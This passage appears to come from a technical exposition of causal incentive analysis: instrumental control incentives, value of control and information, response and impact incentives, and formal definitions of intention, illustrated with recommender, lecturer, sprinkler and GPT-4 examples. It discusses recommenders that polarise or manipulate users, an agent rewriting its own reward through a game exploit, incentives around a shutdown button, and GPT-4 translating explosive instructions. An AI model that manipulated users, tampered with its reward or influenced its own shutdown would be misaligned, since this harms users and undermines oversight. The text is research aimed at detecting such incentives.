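and X is one of the nodes on it. Carey and colleagues let every variable take the values 0 and 1, and choose these functions:

- every node on the path after D copies the node before it;
- every other variable, apart from D, is always 0.

The noise has no effect. Nothing the agent observes can come after D on the path, because the information link back to D would complete a cycle. All observations are therefore 0, and only one decision context occurs. Total utility equals D, so the agent's only optimal choice is D = 1.

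Now let the alternative decision be d = 0. If D were 0, the nodes up to and including X would copy the 0, so X_d = 0. If we set X to 0 while D keeps its actual value of 1, the nodes after X copy the 0, and utility falls from 1 to 0. There is therefore an ICI on X. The same reasoning works if X is D or U.

In the recommender, this is a world where provocative posts polarise every user, and users click if and only if they are polarised. Posts then have no direct effect on clicks. The model still fits the graph, because the direct arrow from posts to clicks allows dependence but does not require it.

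The construction turns off every arrow outside the chosen path, but a designer may be sure that some of those arrows matter. Whenever there is a path, some model in which every arrow matters also has the incentive. To see this, suppose that each variable is occasionally, and independently of the others, set to 1 if an odd number of its parents are 1, and to 0 otherwise, instead of following its usual rule. Every arrow then makes a difference some of the time. If these exceptions are rare enough, D = 1 is still the only optimal choice in every context that can occur, and replacing X with its value under D = 0 still lowers expected utility by nearly 1.

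### Checking a graph

There can be a very large number of paths from D to the utility nodes, but the test does not need to list them. It takes three steps:

1. Start at D, follow the arrows forwards and mark every node reached, including D.
2. Start at the utility nodes, follow the arrows backwards and mark every node reached, including the utility nodes.
3. Keep the nodes that have both marks.

We search for the descendants of the decision and the ancestors of the utility nodes, then intersect the two sets. Each search follows each arrow at most once, so the running time is proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of arrows. This intersection is a standard step in causal graph algorithms. For instance, CIfly's *Finding conditional instruments* uses it in an estimation problem to find the nodes on the directed paths between two variables.

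Carey and colleagues apply the criterion to the lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online. In the full version of the example, attendance depends on the number of graduate students in the class as well as on student illness. The lecturer knows how many graduate students there are, but cannot know in advance who will be ill. She has also read the reviews of her latest paper. The arrows are

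- lecture online → attendance;
- lecture online → test results;
- attendance → test results;
- student illness → attendance;
- number of graduate students → attendance;
- number of graduate students → lecture online (an information link);
- paper reviews → lecture online (an information link).

| Variable | Does the decision reach it? | Does it reach test results? | Does the graph admit an ICI? |
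|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | yes | yes | yes |
| Test results | yes | yes, by a path of length zero | yes |
| Student illness | no | yes | no |
| Number of graduate students | no | yes | no |
| Paper reviews | no | only through the decision | no |

The number of graduate students fails the criterion for the same reason as illness, because the lecturer cannot change it by putting a lecture online. In the caption to their diagram, Carey and colleagues correctly describe control of the reviews as neither possible nor useful. The reviews affect the results only through a decision that the lecturer makes anyway, so being able to set them would not help. The main text therefore cannot be right that the lecturer could benefit from a magical ability to set any variable in the graph.

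The lecturer has no reason to take the reviews into account, but deleting the arrow from the reviews to the decision before running the test would not change the result. An information link ends at D, and a path that leaves D cannot return to it in an acyclic graph, so no path from D uses an information link. The criteria for some other incentives do require this pruning, which matters only when the paths of interest start somewhere other than D. A path that starts at the reviews, for example, can reach the test results by going through the decision.

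*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) presents a Python library that automates the check. The user lists the arrows and names the decision and utility nodes, but need not supply functions or probabilities. The function `admits_ici` then tests a single node, and `admits_ici_list` returns every node that passes. For the content recommender, the library returns the posts, the influenced user opinions and the clicks. Everitt and colleagues mention only the influenced opinions and the clicks for the same graph, but their theorem also covers the posts, which are the decision node. The original opinions and the model of user opinions do not pass, because the recommender's choice of posts affects neither.

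### What a path leaves open

If there is no path, no model with that graph has the incentive, whatever its functions are. A path shows only that some model with that graph has the incentive, and the model that describes the actual system may not. "Admits an ICI" therefore does not mean "has an ICI", or even "probably has one".

In the lecturer's graph, attendance can have no ICI even though a path runs through it to the results. This happens if, as in the earlier example, going online cuts attendance from 80 students to 60 but results suffer only when attendance falls below 30.

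A path can also fail to produce an incentive because its effects cancel. Suppose a recommender's posts determine whether the user clicks, and let X be 1 if they do. Each click earns the company one cent in advertising and costs it one cent in payments to the author of the post. The diagram has two utility nodes, U₁ = X and U₂ = −X, and the paths are

- D → X → U₁;
- D → X → U₂.

The graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X, but this model has none. Replacing X with its value under another decision changes U₁ and U₂ by opposite amounts, so total utility stays at 0 whether or not the user clicks.

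If X copies D, each utility node has an ICI when considered alone, like the two cancelling variables X₁ and X₂ in the previous section. X has no ICI, even though it alone determines both utility nodes.

This cancellation depends on an exact balance. If the payment to the author were 0.99 cents, each click would be worth 0.01 cents to the company, the recommender would choose the posts that get clicks, and X would have an ICI. The attendance example is more robust. If going online cut attendance to 50 or 40 instead of 60, there would still be no ICI, because attendance does not affect the results in that range. So some models can have a path but no incentive without depending on exact numbers.

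A more detailed graph can sometimes rule out an ICI that a coarser one admits. Suppose the recommender's posts affect users' taste in music but not their politics, while clicks depend on their politics but not on their taste in music. If the modeller puts both into a single node called "opinions", there is a path from posts through opinions to clicks, and the graph admits an ICI. If the modeller draws two nodes, neither lies on a path from posts to clicks, so the graph rules out an ICI on either variable. The coarse graph is not wrong, but it omits facts the modeller knew that exclude an ICI.

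A modeller who is unsure whether an arrow belongs in the graph can include it, provided it does not create a cycle. An extra arrow can add paths but cannot remove any, so if the criterion rules out an incentive on a variable with the arrow included, it also rules it out without the arrow. However, the larger graph may admit incentives that the true graph excludes.

### Why the criterion gives no strengths

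Two models with the same graph always get the same result from the criterion, however different their numbers are. The recommender from the previous section shows how much this can hide. Expected clicks were 0.3 − 0.1D + 0.5O, and provocative posts (D = 1) polarised 60% of users, against 10% for apolitical posts. Now replace 0.5, the effect of a polarised opinion on clicks, with a number b:

- provocative posts earn 0.2 + 0.6b expected clicks;
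- apolitical posts earn 0.3 + 0.1b.

There is an ICI on opinion for every nonzero b. With the original b = 0.5, the recommender shows provocative posts, which gain it 0.25 clicks per post through their effect on opinion. With b = 0.01, it shows apolitical posts, and would gain only 0.005 clicks per post if users instead had the opinions that provocative posts would produce. It switches from apolitical to provocative posts when b rises past 0.2. A designer cannot tell from the graph whether b is above or below 0.2 for the real users, although that determines whether the recommender polarises them.

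The same problem arises within a single model. Suppose provocative posts also put some users in a bad mood, raising their share from 20% to 70%, and a bad mood adds 0.02 to expected clicks. The optimal choice in the original recommender is still to show provocative posts. The effect through mood is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 clicks per post, against 0.25 through opinion. Yet mood and opinion have the same position in the graph, with one arrow in from the posts and one arrow out to the clicks. Counting arrows or measuring path lengths would not show the size of an effect, since an effect can pass undiminished through ten nodes or almost vanish in one step.

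To rank incentives, an analyst would need

- how X responds to each decision;
- how utility responds to X while everything outside X follows the actual decision;
- which policies are optimal, which depends on all of the decision's effects on utility and not only on those through X;
- how often each decision context occurs, if the ranking is to cover more than one.

The analyst would also have to choose a measure, because the gap between E[U_{X_d}] and E[U] depends on the alternative decision d and can differ between optimal policies. In the quiz example, the gap was 0.25 under the policy of showing provocative posts and zero under the equally good policy of showing quizzes. One natural choice within a single context is to find the largest gap for each optimal policy and take the smallest of these. This measure is zero exactly when there is no ICI in that context. It is in units of utility,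 so the analyst can use it to rank two variables for the same recommender, but not to compare a recommender that counts clicks with a lecturer who counts test marks.

Fox and colleagues listed a quantitative version of the ICI among the likely extensions of *PyCID*, the Causal Incentives project's library. This extension would first need support for structural causal models, because the library stores conditional probabilities, which do not in general determine nested counterfactuals. The package description for version 0.8.2 still mentions only graphical criteria for incentives. Development appears to have slowed. In August 2025, the open-source software index ecosyste.ms dated the last code change to September 2023.

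## Value of control, value of information, responses and side effects

The instrumental control incentive (ICI) replaced an earlier concept that was too broad. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues defined an "intervention incentive" for variables that an agent would like to control in addition to its own decision. A year later, Carey and colleagues objected that a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it couldn't bring that about, because the definition required only that the program would gain from the resignation. Their "control incentive" added the requirement that the agent's decision can affect the variable. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues renamed the control incentive the instrumental control incentive, because the agent uses control of the variable as a tool for gaining utility. They also restored the 2019 concept's older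 name in decision analysis, *value of control*.

Value of control is still useful, and so are value of information, response incentives and impact incentives, three other concepts that are easy to confuse with the ICI.

### Mr Jones's lawn

Everitt and colleagues use a small example in their blog post. Mr Jones decides each morning whether to turn on his lawn sprinkler. He has seen the weather forecast, and he knows whether his newspaper has arrived. His utility is the greenness of the grass. To include a side effect, suppose that some of the water also reaches the groundwater, too deep for the roots of the grass. The arrows are

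- weather → forecast;
- weather → grass;
- weather → groundwater;
- forecast → sprinkler (an information link);
- newspaper → sprinkler (an information link);
- sprinkler → grass;
- sprinkler → groundwater.

"Weather" here means the conditions already building up in the morning, since a forecast cannot depend on something that happens later.

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and the forecast is right 80% of the time in either kind of weather. The grass is green, with utility 1, if either rain or the sprinkler waters it, but not both. Otherwise, the utility is 0. Jones does best to water exactly when the forecast is dry, which gives an expected utility of 0.8.

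### Value of control

A variable X has positive value of control if the agent could do better by choosing the function of X as well as its own policy:

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π,g} E_π[U_g].

Here g replaces f_X and may use the same inputs, which are X's parents and its noise. This is called a *soft intervention*. Unlike do(X = x), it can leave X dependent on its parents.

The weather has value of control. If Jones could make every day dry, he would water every day and raise his expected utility from 0.8 to 1. But there is no instrumental control incentive on the weather, because the sprinkler does not affect it.

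The forecast also has value of control, but for a different reason. Jones would gain by making it match the weather every day, a change that only a soft intervention can express. Fixing it at "dry" would only hurt him, since he would lose his one source of information and be left with 0.5. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish intervening for control from intervening for better information. The forecast has no ICI either. In the content recommender, the user's original opinions and the model of those opinions also have value of control but no ICI.

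The 2019 paper acknowledges that its definition includes variables the agent cannot influence. It compares such cases to wishing that gravity were weaker, and concedes that they have no implications for behaviour if the diagram is exactly correct. It justifies including them because diagrams are approximations. In the game Super Mario, certain sequences of moves make the program run arbitrary code, which in principle would let an agent rewrite its own reward. A diagram of the game as its designers intended it would have no arrow from the moves to the reward mechanism. In that diagram, the mechanism would still have value of control but would not meet the ICI criterion. An analyst can therefore treat variables with value of control but no ICI as those for which omitting an arrow from the decision would do the most damage.

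Everitt and colleagues describe the ICI as a refinement of value of control. This holds for graphs, since any graph that admits an ICI on a variable other than the decision also admits value of control for it, but it does not hold for every model. Suppose the forecast is always right, so Jones has green grass every day. Value of control measures what the agent could still gain by controlling a variable, and Jones would gain nothing by setting the colour of the grass directly, so the grass has no value of control. There is still an ICI on the grass, because the opposite sprinkler decision would turn it yellow.

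### d-separation and the minimal reduction

A test for value of control can look for a directed path from X to a utility node, but it has to leave out information links that an optimal policy can ignore. For example, the newspaper has a directed path through the sprinkler to the grass, but Jones gains nothing from controlling when his newspaper arrives because he has no reason to let it affect his watering.

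We can find them with a standard tool called *d-separation*. It considers paths that follow arrows in either direction, because information can flow against an arrow as well as along it. For example, wet ground is evidence of rain even though it does not cause rain. Whether a path carries information depends on which variables we already know and on the directions of the arrows at each intermediate node.

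- In a *chain*, A → B → C, knowing B blocks the path. Once Jones has seen the forecast, the weather has no further effect on his decision.
- In a *fork*, A ← B → C, knowing B also blocks the path. The forecast tells us about the grass because both depend on the weather, so it tells us nothing more once we know the weather and whether the sprinkler was on.
- In a *collider*, A → B ← C, the path is blocked until we know B or one of its descendants. A burglar and an earthquake are independent, but if the alarm is ringing, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

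A set of variables Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. X and Y are then independent given Z in every model with that graph. If some path stays open, they are dependent given Z in at least one such model.

An observation X is *nonrequisite* if it is d-separated from all the utility nodes downstream of the decision, given the decision and the other observations. In symbols,

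X ⊥ U^D | (Pa^D ∪ {D}) \ {X},

where Pa^D is the set of observations and U^D the set of utility nodes that D can affect.

To test whether the newspaper is requisite, we condition on the forecast and the sprinkler and look for an open path from the newspaper to the grass. The path newspaper → sprinkler → grass is blocked because it is a chain through the sprinkler, which is known. On the path newspaper → sprinkler ← forecast ← weather → grass, the sprinkler is a collider, so conditioning on it opens the path there, but the known forecast blocks it. The path through the groundwater is also blocked, because it forms a chain at the sprinkler. All three paths are blocked, so the newspaper is nonrequisite. The forecast is requisite because forecast ← weather → grass is a fork at the weather, which Jones does not know.

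Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations produces the *minimal reduction* of the graph. Here only the arrow from newspaper to sprinkler disappears. The criterion for value of control is then as follows:

*A graph admits positive value of control for a variable X other than the decision if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node.*

Everitt and colleagues prove both directions. To see why the criterion is sound, suppose there is no such path and let the agent give X any new function g. This leaves the graph unchanged, so some optimal policy for the altered model still uses only requisite observations. Under that policy X cannot affect utility, so restoring the old function makes no difference. The agent could therefore have obtained just as much utility without controlling X. Analysts had known since Ross Shachter's work in 1986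 that X must at least be an ancestor of a utility node. Removing the nonrequisite links makes this test as strict as any test based on the graph alone can be.

### Value of information

An observation is *material* if losing it would lower the agent's maximum expected utility. The newspaper is not material, but the forecast is, because without it Jones could achieve an expected utility of only 0.5.

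*Value of information* extends the idea to variables that the agent does not observe. A variable X has value of information if it becomes material when we add an information link from X to the decision. If Jones could see the weather itself, he would get 1 instead of 0.8, so weather has value of information. The comparison assumes that he adapts his policy to what he can see. Ronald Howard introduced the concept in 1966, and Everitt and colleagues called it an "observation incentive" in a 2019 paper.

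The graphical criterion applies the same test of requisiteness. A graph admits value of information for X if and only if X is a requisite observation after we add a link from X to the decision. The "only if" direction follows directly from d-separation, since a variable that carries no information about utility cannot help anyone choose. The converse is harder to prove because utility can depend on X without X helping the agent choose. Knowing X may change only how widely utility varies, or raise the expected utility of every decision equally. Everitt and colleagues argue that Nielsen and Jensen's 1999 attempt at a proof established only that utility depends on X, not that knowing X is useful. Their own proof constructs a model in which observing X raises attainable utility.

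The definition of value of information excludes descendants of the decision, because an information link from one of them would create a cycle. An ICI is possible only on a descendant of the decision (or trivially on the decision itself), so no variable in a single-decision diagram can have both value of information and an ICI. The weather has only value of information, and the grass has only an ICI. In the recommender example, the original opinions have value of information, and the influenced opinions can have an ICI.

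Value of information and value of control can also come apart. Everitt and colleagues give two cases based on the system that recommends a calorie intake using a step count:

- Physical activity leaves gym clothes dirty. Dirty clothes could tell the system about exercise that the tracker missed, so they have value of information. Dirtying them makes nobody fitter, so they have no value of control.
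- If the system already knows the tracker's firmware, further facts about the firmware's designer are useless to it. But a more skilful designer would have made a more accurate tracker, so the designer has value of control.

The gym clothes lie downstream of activity, where they can carry information about fitness but have no influence on it.

Like value of control, value of information disregards what the agent is able to do. Carey and colleagues give the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are irreparably broken. Knowing the altitude would still be valuable, but no policy can depend on it if none of the working instruments provides any clue. Predicting behaviour requires knowing what the agent's decision will respond to.

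### Response incentives

A policy *responds* to a variable X if, for some noise setting ε and some value x, the intervention do(X = x) changes the decision:

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε).

There is a *response incentive* on X if every optimal policy responds to X, meaning that some intervention on X would change the agent's decision. The policy stays fixed during the intervention, so the agent cannot adapt to the fact that someone has interfered.

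Jones's optimal policy responds to the forecast, and through it to the weather, which he never observes. If something turned a dry day into a rainy one, the forecast would usually change and the sprinkler would stay off. His policy does not respond to the newspaper. A graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision, whereas an ICI on X requires a path from the decision to X. The weather therefore has a response incentive but no ICI, and the grass has an ICI but no response incentive.

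Everitt and colleagues note that a designer may want a system to respond to its shutdown button. However, the designer would not normally want the system to have an incentive to influence whether anybody presses it. A response incentive also doesn't guarantee obedience, because the definition only requires that the decision change, so a robot that speeds up when told to stop still counts as responding to the instruction.

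In other settings, the response itself is the problem. Suppose a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school, and rewards it for accuracy. Assume that race affects which school a person attends, the school affects their education, and education determines their grade, while gender can affect only the prediction. Only the link from high school to the prediction is requisite, so the minimal reduction removes the link from gender and keeps the path race → high school → predicted grade. The graph therefore admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

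Response incentives matter for *counterfactual fairness*, a standard Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A predictor meets the standard with respect to race if changing an applicant's race, and everything race affects in the model, would not change the distribution of predictions for that applicant. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy violates the standard with respect to an attribute if and only if there is a response incentive on that attribute. Without a response incentive on race, a predictor could still treat applicants differently by race, but doing so would not make it more accurate.

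Checking for value of information would not have revealed the problem, because race adds nothing to a prediction that already uses the high school. If the university withholds the high school, the response incentive on race disappears, but race gains value of information, so a predictor that later got access to race or a close proxy could use it. An ICI analysis would not help in either version, since a prediction cannot change an applicant's race.

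Value of information is more helpful for working out what an observation is used for. Everitt and colleagues imagine two universities that both base admissions on the department an applicant chooses, which depends partly on gender. One university uses this choice to fill the right number of places in each department. The other uses it to skew the balance of men and women among its students. Gender influences admission through the choice of department at both universities, but only the second would benefit from knowing an applicant's gender, which it may be inferring from that choice.

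### Impact incentives

None of these concepts covers an effect that the agent has no use for. Everitt and colleagues point out that if a variable has no influence on utility, there is no ICI on it, even if every optimal policy affects it in the same way. Jones's watering raises the groundwater, but he gains nothing from that. Similarly, if people click on provocative posts only because they already like them, a recommender that shows those posts may polarise its users even though the polarisation produces no clicks.

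*Impact incentives* cover both kinds of influence, useful or not. They compare the agent's behaviour with a baseline policy π′. Let X^π be the value of X under policy π, let δ be a measure of distance between values of X, and choose a threshold c > 0. There is an incentive to impact X if every optimal policy π satisfies

E[δ(X^π, X^π′)] > c,

with the same noise under both policies.

An impact incentive is always relative to a chosen baseline. Suppose the groundwater rises by one unit if it rains and by one more if the sprinkler is on. Jones waters on half of all days, so if the baseline is never to water, the expected distance is 0.5, and there is an impact incentive for any threshold below that. If the baseline is to follow the forecast, as Jones already does, the distance is zero and there is no impact incentive.

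A graph admits an impact incentive on X if and only if X and at least one utility node are both descendants of the decision. The utility node need not be a descendant of X. If the decision does not affect X, then X has the same value under every policy. If the decision affects no utility node, all policies are equally good, so following the baseline is optimal and has no impact on X. Conversely, if X and a utility node are both descendants of the decision, there is a model in which both equal the decision. The agent must choose 1 to maximize utility, while a baseline of always choosing 0 gives X a different value.

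Every structure node that satisfies the ICI criterion also satisfies this one. In a particular model, however, there can be an ICI without an impact incentive. In the earlier example where provocative and apolitical posts both yielded 0.35 expected clicks, there was an ICI on opinion although every policy was optimal. Any baseline policy is therefore optimal, so there is no impact incentive on opinion relative to any baseline.

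Some AI safety researchers have proposed reducing side effects with an *impact measure*, a penalty for moving a variable away from its baseline. The agent then maximises the expected value of

U − λ δ(X^π, X^π′),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. For any level of expected U that the agent ends up with, the penalty favours the policy that reaches it with the least expected impact. If the penalty applies to groundwater, with no watering as the baseline, then on days with a dry forecast Jones gets 0.8 − λ by watering and 0.2 by not watering. He stops watering altogether once λ exceeds 0.6.

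The penalty also creates an ICI on groundwater, where there was none before. Groundwater now affects the objective, so Jones has a reason to control it, if only to keep it where it would otherwise have been. A designer may want this. For example, if political activists are using a platform to radicalise its users, the company might want its recommender to counteract them and hold opinions steady. But the penalty would be a poor choice if the aim were a system that has no incentive to control users' opinions.

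An impact measure of this form has the same measurement problem as the ICI, because it depends on what X would have been under the baseline. An alternative is to penalise the difference between the distributions of X under the two policies, which can be estimated from experiments alone. This is a weaker safeguard, because a recommender that moved a thousand users from left to right and another thousand from right to left would leave the distribution of opinions unchanged.

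### The five incentives compared

The table shows which incentives the lawn graph admits. With the numbers above and never watering as the baseline, the model actually has every incentive marked "yes".

| Variable | Value of control | Value of information | Response incentive | ICI | Impact incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Forecast | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
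| Newspaper | no | no | no | no | no |
| Grass | yes | undefined | no | yes | yes |
| Groundwater | no | undefined | no | no | yes |

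## Whether an incentive amounts to an intention

An instrumental control incentive (ICI) on users' opinions means that a recommender's decision affects its clicks through those opinions. It does not follow that the recommender shows a post in order to change them. In one of the earlier examples, there was an ICI on opinion even though provocative posts polarised users and polarisation reduced clicks. To say that an agent acts in order to influence X, we have to know that its effect on X is part of the reason for its choice.

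Machine-learning researchers often avoid the word "intention". *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) mentions a paper on manipulation that says only that a system acts "as if" it were pursuing an incentive, and another that defines lying by language models without reference to intent because the term has no clear meaning for such models. It proposes a definition of intention that does not depend on whether the system has a mind. An agent chose its action for its effect on an outcome X if another action would have been just as good had X been guaranteed to turn out the same way whatever the agent did.

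For example, suppose Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would not start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

### Three versions of the test

The idea comes from work on how people judge each other. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) applied influence diagrams to trolley problems. In its version, an agent intends a smallest set of nodes whose removal from the diagram would change the optimal policy. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one man. The agent would throw the switch even if the side track were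 empty, but not if the main track were empty, because throwing it takes a little effort. It therefore intends to save the five but not to kill the man. In the "loop" variant, the side track rejoins the main track, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. The agent then intends to hit him but not to kill him, since the trolley would stop even if he survived.

In the paper's experiment, 100 people answered online questions about eleven arrangements of people on the two tracks, including whether the agent threw the switch in order to kill those on the side track. The model's predictions correlated with the answers at 0.97. However, the arrangements differed only in how many people stood on each track and whether one was the agent's brother, so the experiment mainly tested how observers infer what an agent values. For the loop, the paper relied on earlier findings that people consider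 throwing the switch less permissible there. In both cases, the evidence is about how people attribute intentions, and these attributions could be wrong.

Removing a node leaves its children without one of their inputs. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, a paper written with Kleiman-Weiner, fixes the node's value instead. Let a be the chosen action and a′ an alternative. The agent intends to affect X if

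E_{a′}[U_{X_a}] ≥ E_a[U],

where the left-hand side is the expected utility of doing a′ while X takes the value it would have had under a.

An agent can also have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice donates to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, and she would keep her money if she could have only one of these benefits. The definition therefore allows several variables to be fixed together, and the agent intends to affect X if X belongs to a smallest set that satisfies the inequality. Alice also gets the charity's newsletter, but the inequality holds without the newsletter in the set, so she does not intend to get it.

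The result of the test depends on which alternatives we consider. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist, Daniel, who can fund five schools and four clinics, or two schools and five clinics, or nothing. Each school or clinic is worth one unit of utility to him, and running either programme costs one unit, so he picks the first programme, for a total of 8. If doing nothing is the only alternative, he intends to support both schools and clinics, because guaranteeing just the schools or just the clinics would not make doing nothing as good as the first programme. If the second programme is also an alternative, he would switch to it if the five schools were guaranteed, because his total would then be 9. Under the test, he then intends to support only schools.

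The choice of alternatives also matters for the recommender that had no ICI on opinion because it could get as many clicks with quizzes as with provocative posts. Suppose it shows provocative posts. If we compare them only with apolitical posts, it intends to affect opinions. If the alternatives include quizzes, it has no such intention, because quizzes are already as good with nothing fixed, so the smallest set is empty.

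The inequality identifies which variables an agent intends to affect, but not which values it intends them to take. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) add a second step, in which the agent intends the possible value with the highest expected utility. Ward and colleagues object that the agent may be unable to bring about that value. In their example, a recommender maximises watch time, and its users sometimes fall asleep with the app running. This produces the most watch time, but the recommender cannot make anybody fall asleep. Under the 2018 rule, the recommender intends only the watch time from sleeping users, and not the watch time that its choice of content causes.

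The 2024 definition fixes X only in certain settings of the noise, and requires the set of settings to be as small as possible too. A sleeping user would "watch" whatever the recommender showed, so the set excludes settings in which the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

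The words "in the agent's own model" matter, as the paper's example shows. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis caused the death he wanted, but he did not intend to cause it by hitting the pedestrian, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle. Intention therefore depends on a particular agent's beliefs and actual policy, whereas an ICI depends on the environment and on every policy that is optimal in it.

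### Incentives without intentions, and the reverse

The two notions can differ even if the agent's beliefs are correct and only one policy is optimal. Each row of the table is a different recommender. As before, provocative posts (D = 1) polarise 60% of users and apolitical posts (D = 0) polarise 10%. O is 1 for a polarised user. In all four rows, provocative posts are the only optimal choice, and the alternative is to show apolitical posts.

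| Expected clicks | Provocative posts | Provocative posts, opinions as under apolitical | Apolitical posts | Apolitical posts, opinions as under provocative | ICI on opinion? | Intention to affect opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 − 0.1D + 0.5O | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 | yes | yes |
| 0.3 + 0.5D − 0.2O | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.18 | yes | no |
| 0.3 + 0.4DO | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.30 | yes | no |
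| 0.2 + 0.3D + 0.6O − 0.6DO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.56 | no | yes |

There is an instrumental control incentive if the first two numbers in a row differ, and an intention if the fourth number is at least as large as the first.

The first row describes the original recommender. If its users were going to be polarised anyway, it would do better to show them apolitical posts, so polarising them is its reason for showing provocative ones.

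In the second row, polarisation lowers the recommender's reward. The recommender shows provocative posts because people click on them. It would still show them if users were going to be polarised regardless, since apolitical posts would then earn only 0.18. It has an ICI on opinion, but it does not show provocative posts in order to polarise its users.

The third row is harder. The recommender benefits from polarisation, yet the test finds no intention, because polarised users click more only on provocative posts, and fixing their opinions as polarised would not raise clicks on apolitical ones. The extra clicks depend on both the opinion and the provocative post, much as Alice has several reasons for donating, but the graph has no second variable to fix. If the modeller adds a node for the post's tone between the decision and clicks, fixing tone and opinion together would make the apolitical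 choice just as good, while fixing either alone would not. The test then finds that the recommender intends to affect opinion, although the system itself has not changed.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same sensitivity in their own examples. In one, a student studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. The grades and the job each add 10 to her utility, and studying subtracts 1. Guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job, so the grades alone form a smallest set, and by the test she does not intend to get the job. If the modeller adds a node for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, the job and the accomplishment form another smallest set, and she does intend to get the job. In a SCIM, a separate utility node for the grades has the same effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also show that the agent in the loop problem intends to kill the man if a single node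 stands for both hitting and killing him. They conclude that intention depends on the model and that people may disagree about which model is right.

The fourth row has an intention without an ICI. Users click on provocative posts half the time whatever their opinions, but on apolitical posts 80% of the time if polarised and 20% if not. Polarisation doesn't increase the clicks the recommender actually receives. But if users were certain to be polarised anyway, the recommender would switch to apolitical posts and earn 0.56, so by the test, it intends to polarise them. This is hard to accept, since it chooses provocative posts because they work equally well on everybody. An analyst can exclude such cases by also requiring an ICI.

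### Why both notions have the same graphical criterion

Despite these differences, Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as an ICI. If an agent intentionally causes an outcome of X, there is a directed path from its decision through X to a utility node. Conversely, any graph with such a path has some model in which the agent intentionally causes an outcome of X.

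The first half holds because, without a path, replacing X with its value under another decision never changes utility. The third and fourth numbers in a row of the table would then be equal, so replacing X could not make the alternative as good as the chosen decision. X also could not be one of several reasons, because dropping it from any set would make no difference, so no smallest set contains it.

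The second half needs only one model, and the one used earlier for the ICI works. In that model, each node on the path copies the node before it. If the agent chose D = 0 but X took the value it has under D = 1, utility would rise from 0 to 1, so there is an intention as well as an ICI.

The criterion shows only whether some model with the graph has the property, so two notions can share the criterion and still classify a particular model differently. All four recommenders have a path from posts through opinion to clicks, and we cannot distinguish them by the graph.

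An intention also depends on the agent's beliefs, so the graph used to assess it may differ from the true graph used to assess the instrumental control incentive (ICI). A recommender that wrongly models opinions as affecting clicks could intend to polarise its users even if the true graph had no such path. Removing the path from the environment rules out the ICI, but it rules out the intention only if the agent's model also lacks the path.

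### Testing for intention from behaviour

An observer usually doesn't know an AI system's beliefs or utility function, so Ward and colleagues add a definition that uses only behaviour. The observer makes an outcome certain in the real environment and lets the system adapt. The system "behaviourally intends" the outcome if its policy changes and would not have changed had the observer fixed any smaller set of outcomes or settings. In the test for a response incentive, by contrast, the policy stays fixed during the intervention.

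The behavioural definition provably agrees with the one based on beliefs under two conditions. The system must find an optimal policy in every altered environment, and it must prefer its original policy to the alternative only when the original earns strictly more. Without these conditions, almost anything that adapts can count as having intentions under the behavioural definition.

Ward and colleagues first apply their definition of intention to agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained on that version kept running to the end even when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it. Its policy stayed the same when it was guaranteed to get the coin, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its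 reason for running right. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed course, so it did intend to get the coin. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check every combination of outcomes, which the full definition requires.

They then tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, by adding a sentence to a prompt and checking whether the reply's meaning changed.

- A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. This is evidence that it had intended to get the user to seek help.
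- With instructions to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but carried on if the user mentioned an apple.
- When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey". Once the user had said that, it moved on to "banana". Under the definition, it intended the intermediate step too.

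These are single conversations chosen as demonstrations, so they do not show how reliably GPT-4 behaves this way. Someone also has to judge whether a reply has changed in substance. For example, the paper counts GPT-4's hint after "apple" as the same policy, although it was worded differently from the first hint.

A deeper problem is that a sentence added to a prompt both guarantees an outcome and gives the model new information, and either could change the reply. In another conversation, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, much as Louis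 did not recognise his uncle, in which case the outcome was unintentional. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless, in which case the outcome may have been intentional.

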